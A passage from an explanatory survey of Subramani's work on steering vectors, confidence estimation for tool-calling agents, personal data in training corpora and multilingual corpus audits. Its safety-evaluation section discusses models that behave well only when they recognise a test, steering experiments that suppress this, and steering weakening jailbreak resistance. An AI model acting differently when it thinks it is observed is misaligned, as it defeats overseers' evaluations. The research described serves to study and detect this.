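The difference of means did badly here, with a third of the prompt's effect and far more damage. On prompts in four other languages, its effect stayed about the same, but its losses of relevance and fluency roughly doubled. It held up relatively well with few training examples, as the 2022 offset had. Yang and colleagues found that methods that learn the intervention generally offer a better trade-off than those that only average or extract directions. This partly supports optimising vectors, though the most effective learned method in the table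 also adjusts the strength for each token, which a fixed vector can't do. Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, so the ranking might differ at another layer.

General ability tests can miss the most worrying side effects of steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering usually changed accuracy on two knowledge benchmarks by less than 5 points, but made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

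Subramani's later work gives a related reason to be careful about targeted intervention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how specific a circuit is to its task, using five models and six tasks. When the paper defined circuits by attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task more than disabling other tasks' circuits did, but only by 0.7 percentage points with one method for finding circuits and 5.4 points with the other. This is because circuits for different tasks share most of their components.

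Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they were inconsistent. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. Li and Subramani say that their results "apply less directly" to steering along a direction, which changes part of a hidden state instead of disabling a component. That seems right, since two concepts can have different directions within the same layer. The side effects of steering therefore have to be measured separately.

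### Steering in safety evaluations

AI developers now use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of this "evaluation awareness". Anthropic examined the effects in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes similar work on a 2026 model. Prompting is a poor substitute because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it more suspicious.

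The side effects of steering make such experiments harder to interpret. If a model behaves worse under steering, it may have been behaving well only because it recognised the test, or the vector may have weakened its safety behaviour in some other way. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by comparing the vector with controls that should disturb the model about as much. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses vectors of equal length and vectors built from shuffled labels as controls, and *SteerCheck* (2026) matches its controls by how much they change the model's output on unrelated text. If a control vector causes the same misbehaviour, the result is only weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

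The question matters more as models get better at recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos 5.2's internals and linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the system card includes little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. A well-controlled suppression experiment is one way to get that estimate.

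Anthropic has also considered steering as a safeguard in a released product. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company announced in June 2026 that it would covertly limit Fable 5's help with frontier model development, with steering vectors among the possible methods. It reversed the policy within 48 hours, after strong criticism for hiding the intervention from users. The reliability results give a second reason for concern, because users could not tell whether steering had caused a bad answer.

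In their 2022 paper, Subramani and colleagues recommended against using their method in high-stakes settings and warned that even steering from toxic to non-toxic text doesn't guarantee that the toxic content will go away.

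## Estimating when to trust a model's output, and auditing its training data

Steering vectors use a model's hidden states to change its output, and Subramani's later work uses those states to estimate the probability that an output is correct. These estimates matter most for agents that call tools through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other commands. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) give two examples of wrong calls in *MICE for CATs*. An agent that looks up Venus Williams's grand slam titles instead of Serena's only misinforms the user, but an agent asked to delete a file called "slash.txt" could instead run a command that erases the entire file system.

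For any language model, multiplying the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote gives a rough estimate of whether its output is correct. This "raw confidence" is a poor guide. It shrinks with length, so a correct answer of thirty tokens, each with a probability of 0.97, scores only 0.40. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

### How MICE works

MICE stands for "model-internal confidence estimators". Subramani and colleagues started from the hypothesis that an answer that takes shape gradually over the second half of the network deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few layers. The final probabilities could be identical in the two cases. MICE has four steps:

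1. The model writes its output y, taking the most probable token each time.
2. At every earlier layer i, one multiplies the hidden states by W, the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer. This technique is known as the logit lens. Taking the highest-scoring token at each position gives a preliminary text y⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. BERTScore measures how similar each y⁽ⁱ⁾ is to y. It uses a separate language model to match the tokens of the two texts, so near-synonyms earn partial credit.
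4. A small classifier takes these scores and the raw confidence, and gives the probability that y is correct. It learns to do this from outputs that people or software have already marked as right or wrong.

For a model with 32 layers, the classifier therefore receives 31 similarity scores and one raw confidence. The paper shows what the layers of Llama 3 8B produce for a question about rain in Sydney. Layers 5 and 15 produce gibberish, layer 25 produces "weather" and "Sydney" among stray symbols, and layer 31 produces something close to the final call.

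Subramani and colleagues tried two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The random forest did better.

### When to act on an estimate

Suppose a correct call gains 1 unit, a wrong one costs c units, and doing nothing gains 0. If the call has probability p of being correct, the expected gain from making it is p − (1 − p)c. This is positive when

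p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 0.9. The threshold is 0.5 if the harm and benefit are equal, and 0.1 if the harm is a ninth of the benefit.

The rule needs calibrated estimates, so that, for example, about 90 per cent of the calls with an estimate of 0.9 are correct. But if a model is right half the time, an estimator that gives every call an estimate of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and still useless, because its estimates don't distinguish correct calls from incorrect ones. Subramani and colleagues therefore also measured utility, the average gain per query for an agent that follows the rule.

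### The tool-calling test

The test used a synthetic dataset of English queries for 50 APIs, with 1,500 examples for training the classifier and 750 for testing. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the dataset's answer. Subramani and colleagues compared MICE with two standard ways of recalibrating the raw confidence. Histogram regression replaces each confidence with the accuracy of training examples that had similar confidence, and kernel regression is a smoother version of this.

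All of these methods were well calibrated. On a measure where 0 is perfect, the raw confidence had an error of 0.18 to 0.31 across the three Llama models, the random forest 0.03 to 0.04, and the two baselines 0.03 to 0.05. MICE's advantage was in utility:

| Model | Medium risk (threshold 0.5): best baseline | Medium risk: MICE | High risk (threshold 0.9): best baseline | High risk: MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
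| Llama 3 8B | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.017 | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

The baselines scored zero at high risk because they never let the agent act. Trusting the raw confidence was far worse, with utilities from −0.32 to −1.53. MICE's gains over the baselines were statistically significant except for the smallest model at high risk.

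They are still small compared with what a perfect estimator would achieve. At low risk, several methods have the same utility of 0.356 for Llama 3 8B, presumably because they approved every call. If so, about 42 per cent of the model's calls were correct, and a perfect estimator would score 0.42 at every risk level. MICE gets about a quarter of that at medium risk and 6 per cent of it at high risk.

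Raw confidence was the most important single feature, but MICE seems to do more than recalibrate it. A random forest that used only the layer scores still beat the best baseline on all three models, with average utilities across all risk levels of 0.129 against 0.118, 0.095 against 0.063, and 0.095 against 0.057, so the layers evidently contain information that raw confidence lacks. The results give less support to the idea that gradual refinement makes an answer trustworthy. The later layers were more useful than the earlier ones for only two of the three models, and Subramani and colleagues found no other clear pattern in how the classifiers weighted the layers.

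To test MICE on unfamiliar tools, Subramani and his coauthors trained it on 49 APIs, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 50. MICE was no longer statistically distinguishable from the baselines, although the baselines had the benefit of training on examples from every API. At high risk, the random forest version of MICE had negative utility for all three models, so the agent would have done better never to act. The abstract's claim that MICE "can generalize zero-shot to unseen APIs" is therefore generous. A developer who adds a dangerous new tool should collect labelled examples of its use before relying on MICE.

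MICE also needs access to hidden states, which users of closed models don't have, and it was tested on one dataset and one model family. It is slow because the BERTScore model has to run for every layer. Subramani and colleagues later estimated that a query takes 40 to 50 times as long as plain generation if the language model and the BERTScore model are the same size. The overhead is proportionally smaller for a larger language model.

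### From text comparisons to activations

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, removed the expensive steps by giving the classifier the hidden states themselves, without decoding them into text. ACUTE stands for "activation-based confidence, utility, and trust estimation". For each layer j, it averages the hidden states over the T tokens of the output:

h̄⁽ʲ⁾ = (1/T) Σ_t h_t⁽ʲ⁾

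The simplest version trains a random forest on the average from a single layer. Another approximates MICE with less computation by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's average and the last layer's. A third uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, to reduce each layer to 10 or 20 numbers, and combines the results from every layer. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, running the trained classifier took 0.00007 seconds per example, while generating the output took 15.75 seconds.

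The paper also introduces a new measure of utility, EURO, for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". The MICE measure assumed that doing nothing is worth 0 whether the rejected call was right or wrong. EURO lets the user assign any value to each outcome, as long as trusting is better for correct outputs and rejecting is better for wrong ones. Only the resulting threshold τ then matters:

EURO = [(1 − τ) × correct outputs trusted + τ × wrong outputs rejected] / [(1 − τ) × all correct outputs + τ × all wrong outputs]

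A perfect estimator, or oracle, scores 1, and one that is always wrong scores 0. Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are correct, and an estimator gives 0.75 to every correct output and 0.25 to every wrong one. At τ = 0.5 it accepts all the correct outputs and rejects all the wrong ones, so EURO is 1. At τ = 0.9 it accepts none, and EURO is (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 50) / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 50) = 45/50 = 0.9.

This estimator separates right from wrong perfectly, yet its calibration error is 0.25, while an estimator that always gives 50 per cent has an error of 0. Averaging EURO over all thresholds correctly ranks the first estimator higher, at about 0.94 compared with 0.75.

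Subramani and colleagues tested ACUTE on six models from four families. The tasks were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), a new set of tool calls, and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers. The table compares the best version of ACUTE on each task with the better of the same two recalibration baselines, averaged over the six models.

| Task | EURO: baseline | EURO: ACUTE | Calibration error: baseline | Calibration error: ACUTE |
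|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| MMLU | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Summaries | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The baseline's EURO of 0.78 is weak. In a separate experiment on the tool calls, an estimator that gave every output the same probability, the model's average accuracy, scored 0.777, so the baseline was no more useful than knowing how often the model is right. Subramani also says in the retrospective that the baselines collapse to this constant estimate. ACUTE is a substantial improvement, covering a little under half the distance from there to a perfect score.

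On tool calls, ACUTE's calibration error is three times the baseline's. Subramani and colleagues report that the differences in calibration error are not statistically significant, but an error of 0.06 could matter when the threshold is 0.9. They found that recalibrating ACUTE's estimates generally reduced the error without reducing EURO.

The gain on summaries is tiny, and the task is a weaker test of whether an output can be trusted. A summary counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, reached 0.3. A good summary could therefore fail because it used different words, while one that reversed a key claim could pass because it copied the rest of the reference. The classifier learns to predict this score, so it has the same faults.

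The single-layer results may be slightly too high. The paper reports the best layer in each third of the network and describes only training and evaluation sets, so the choice of layer apparently relied on the evaluation results. The versions that combine all layers don't require this choice and do about as well, so the choice can't explain most of the gain. On MMLU, the signal was very weak at the first layer, grew stronger through the middle of the network and levelled off about two thirds of the way through.

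Adding raw confidence to ACUTE's features made almost no difference, although it had been the most important feature in MICE. Hidden states seem to preserve useful information that MICE lost by reducing each layer to one similarity score. ACUTE still needs labelled examples, but not many. With one Gemma model on tool calls, most versions of ACUTE did better with 25 training examples than the baselines did with 1,000.

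ACUTE, like MICE, can't be run by someone who sees only a model's text. Subramani and colleagues answer that developers always have access to their own models and have a commercial reason to make them trustworthy. Users of a closed model would have to trust the developer's estimates, though they could check those estimates with EURO if they had enough outputs they knew to be correct or incorrect.

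### Personal information in training data

A model's output can also be harmful because it is accurate, for example if it reveals somebody's phone number. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, studied how much information of this kind is in the text that developers use for training. They drew on legal definitions from several countries to sort personal information into six types:

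- characteristics from birth, such as nationality
- statuses acquired in society, such as immunisation status
- membership of social groups, such as a sports team
- strings of characters, such as email addresses and card numbers
- records, such as medical files
- details of a situation, such as a GPS location

They also defined four levels of risk, from information that applies to a large group to information that identifies one person and reveals something sensitive about them.

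The experiments focused on character strings, which are risky but relatively easy for software to find. Subramani and colleagues ran two detectors on C4 and the Pile, two large English corpora. One was a set of regular expressions, which are patterns that describe what a string looks like, and the other was Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with machine learning. For C4, they then manually checked 200 detections of each type from each detector. They did this themselves because hiring annotators would have exposed the information to more people.

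Presidio was right about 99 per cent of the email addresses it flagged and 95.5 per cent of the phone numbers, which implies that C4 contains roughly 9 million email addresses and 19 million phone numbers. But only 2.5 per cent of the credit card numbers it flagged were real, and none of the US social security numbers were. The regular expressions flagged 5.3 million social security numbers in C4, and every one in the sample checked was false too. Raw detection counts are therefore almost meaningless for some types of personal information. Checking flagged items also can't show how much personal information both detectors missed.

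In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether models reproduce such information when given ordinary prompts. A steering vector could also make a frozen model write an email address, but the address might be stored in the vector. They wrote more precise detectors, ran them on the Pile and confirmed 483 real instances by hand. They then gave models from the Pythia family, which EleutherAI had trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each instance and let them continue.

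Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6 per cent of the instances word for word, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent. Pythia-6.9b's rate was 19.6 per cent for email addresses, 14.2 per cent for IP addresses and 3 to 5 per cent for phone numbers. Phone numbers make up 29 per cent of the test set but less than 2 per cent of the estimated total in the Pile. Weighting the types by how common they are in the Pile would raise the overall rate to about 18 per cent, although the sample wasn't random in other respects either.

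Not all of this is necessarily memorisation. A model may have guessed the answer from the preceding text, as when a person's name and employer suggest an email address. Subramani and colleagues did not check this against similar text from outside the training data, which would have shown how often a model can guess correctly.

Their results from partly trained models are a reason to want one. According to the abstract, memorisation increases with training, but the paper also reports that the average similarity between the model's continuation and the real string stayed about the same from step 70,000 to the final step, 143,000. Pythia models make roughly one pass through the Pile, so by step 70,000 the model should have seen only about half of the documents. Copies of the same string elsewhere in the corpus, or guessing from context, may explain much of that similarity, though the effect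 on someone whose address appears in the output is much the same either way.

Subramani and colleagues recommend that developers filter and anonymise training data aggressively. This would also remove or alter many strings that are not phone numbers, because only about 22 per cent of what their main phone detector flagged was real, compared with 77 per cent for email addresses.

### The multilingual audit and Masakhane

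For many languages, a bigger problem than personal information is that a corpus contains little of the text it is supposed to. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), volunteers checked 205 corpora, each for one language or language pair, from five public datasets that developers had collected automatically. Subramani was one of about 50 authors.

The volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each corpus and marked each line as correct, a wrong translation, the wrong language or not language at all. They found no correct lines in 15 of the corpora. Kreutzer and colleagues describe these corpora as having no usable text, which slightly overstates the result, since a sample of 100 could easily miss the good lines if they made up 1 or 2 per cent of a corpus. In WikiMatrix, a collection of translated sentences from Wikipedia, fewer than half of the sampled lines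 were correct in 19 of the 20 corpora they checked.

Averages over a whole dataset hide such failures because languages with more text count for more. In CCAligned, another collection of translations, 54 per cent of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 29 per cent when they were weighted equally. Many of the errors were easy to find. Volunteers who didn't know a language could often judge its corpus with a dictionary and a web search, so the developers could have done the same.

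The paper lists Subramani under both AI2 and Masakhane, a research community for African languages. According to *Masakhane* (2020), the community was founded in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning meeting. Subramani's CV lists membership in Masakhane as a researcher from May 2020 to May 2022 and co-organising the AfricaNLP workshop in 2021.

Masakhane's best-known early paper is *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020). Subramani is not a named author, and the paper is not listed on the curriculum vitae. The first listed author is the symbol ∀, which stands for the whole community, but that doesn't justify crediting Subramani with any particular part of the work.

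Nekoto and colleagues argue that translation research on African languages suffers when the people who choose the data, build the models and judge the results don't speak the languages. The Masakhane community therefore let anyone join, without requiring formal training or assigning fixed roles. Newcomers followed tutorials to train translation models on Google's online notebooks, and experienced researchers mentored them. Someone who joined to get translated teaching material could later collect data or build a model. Within about a year, the community had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and speakers evaluated the translations for about a third of those languages.
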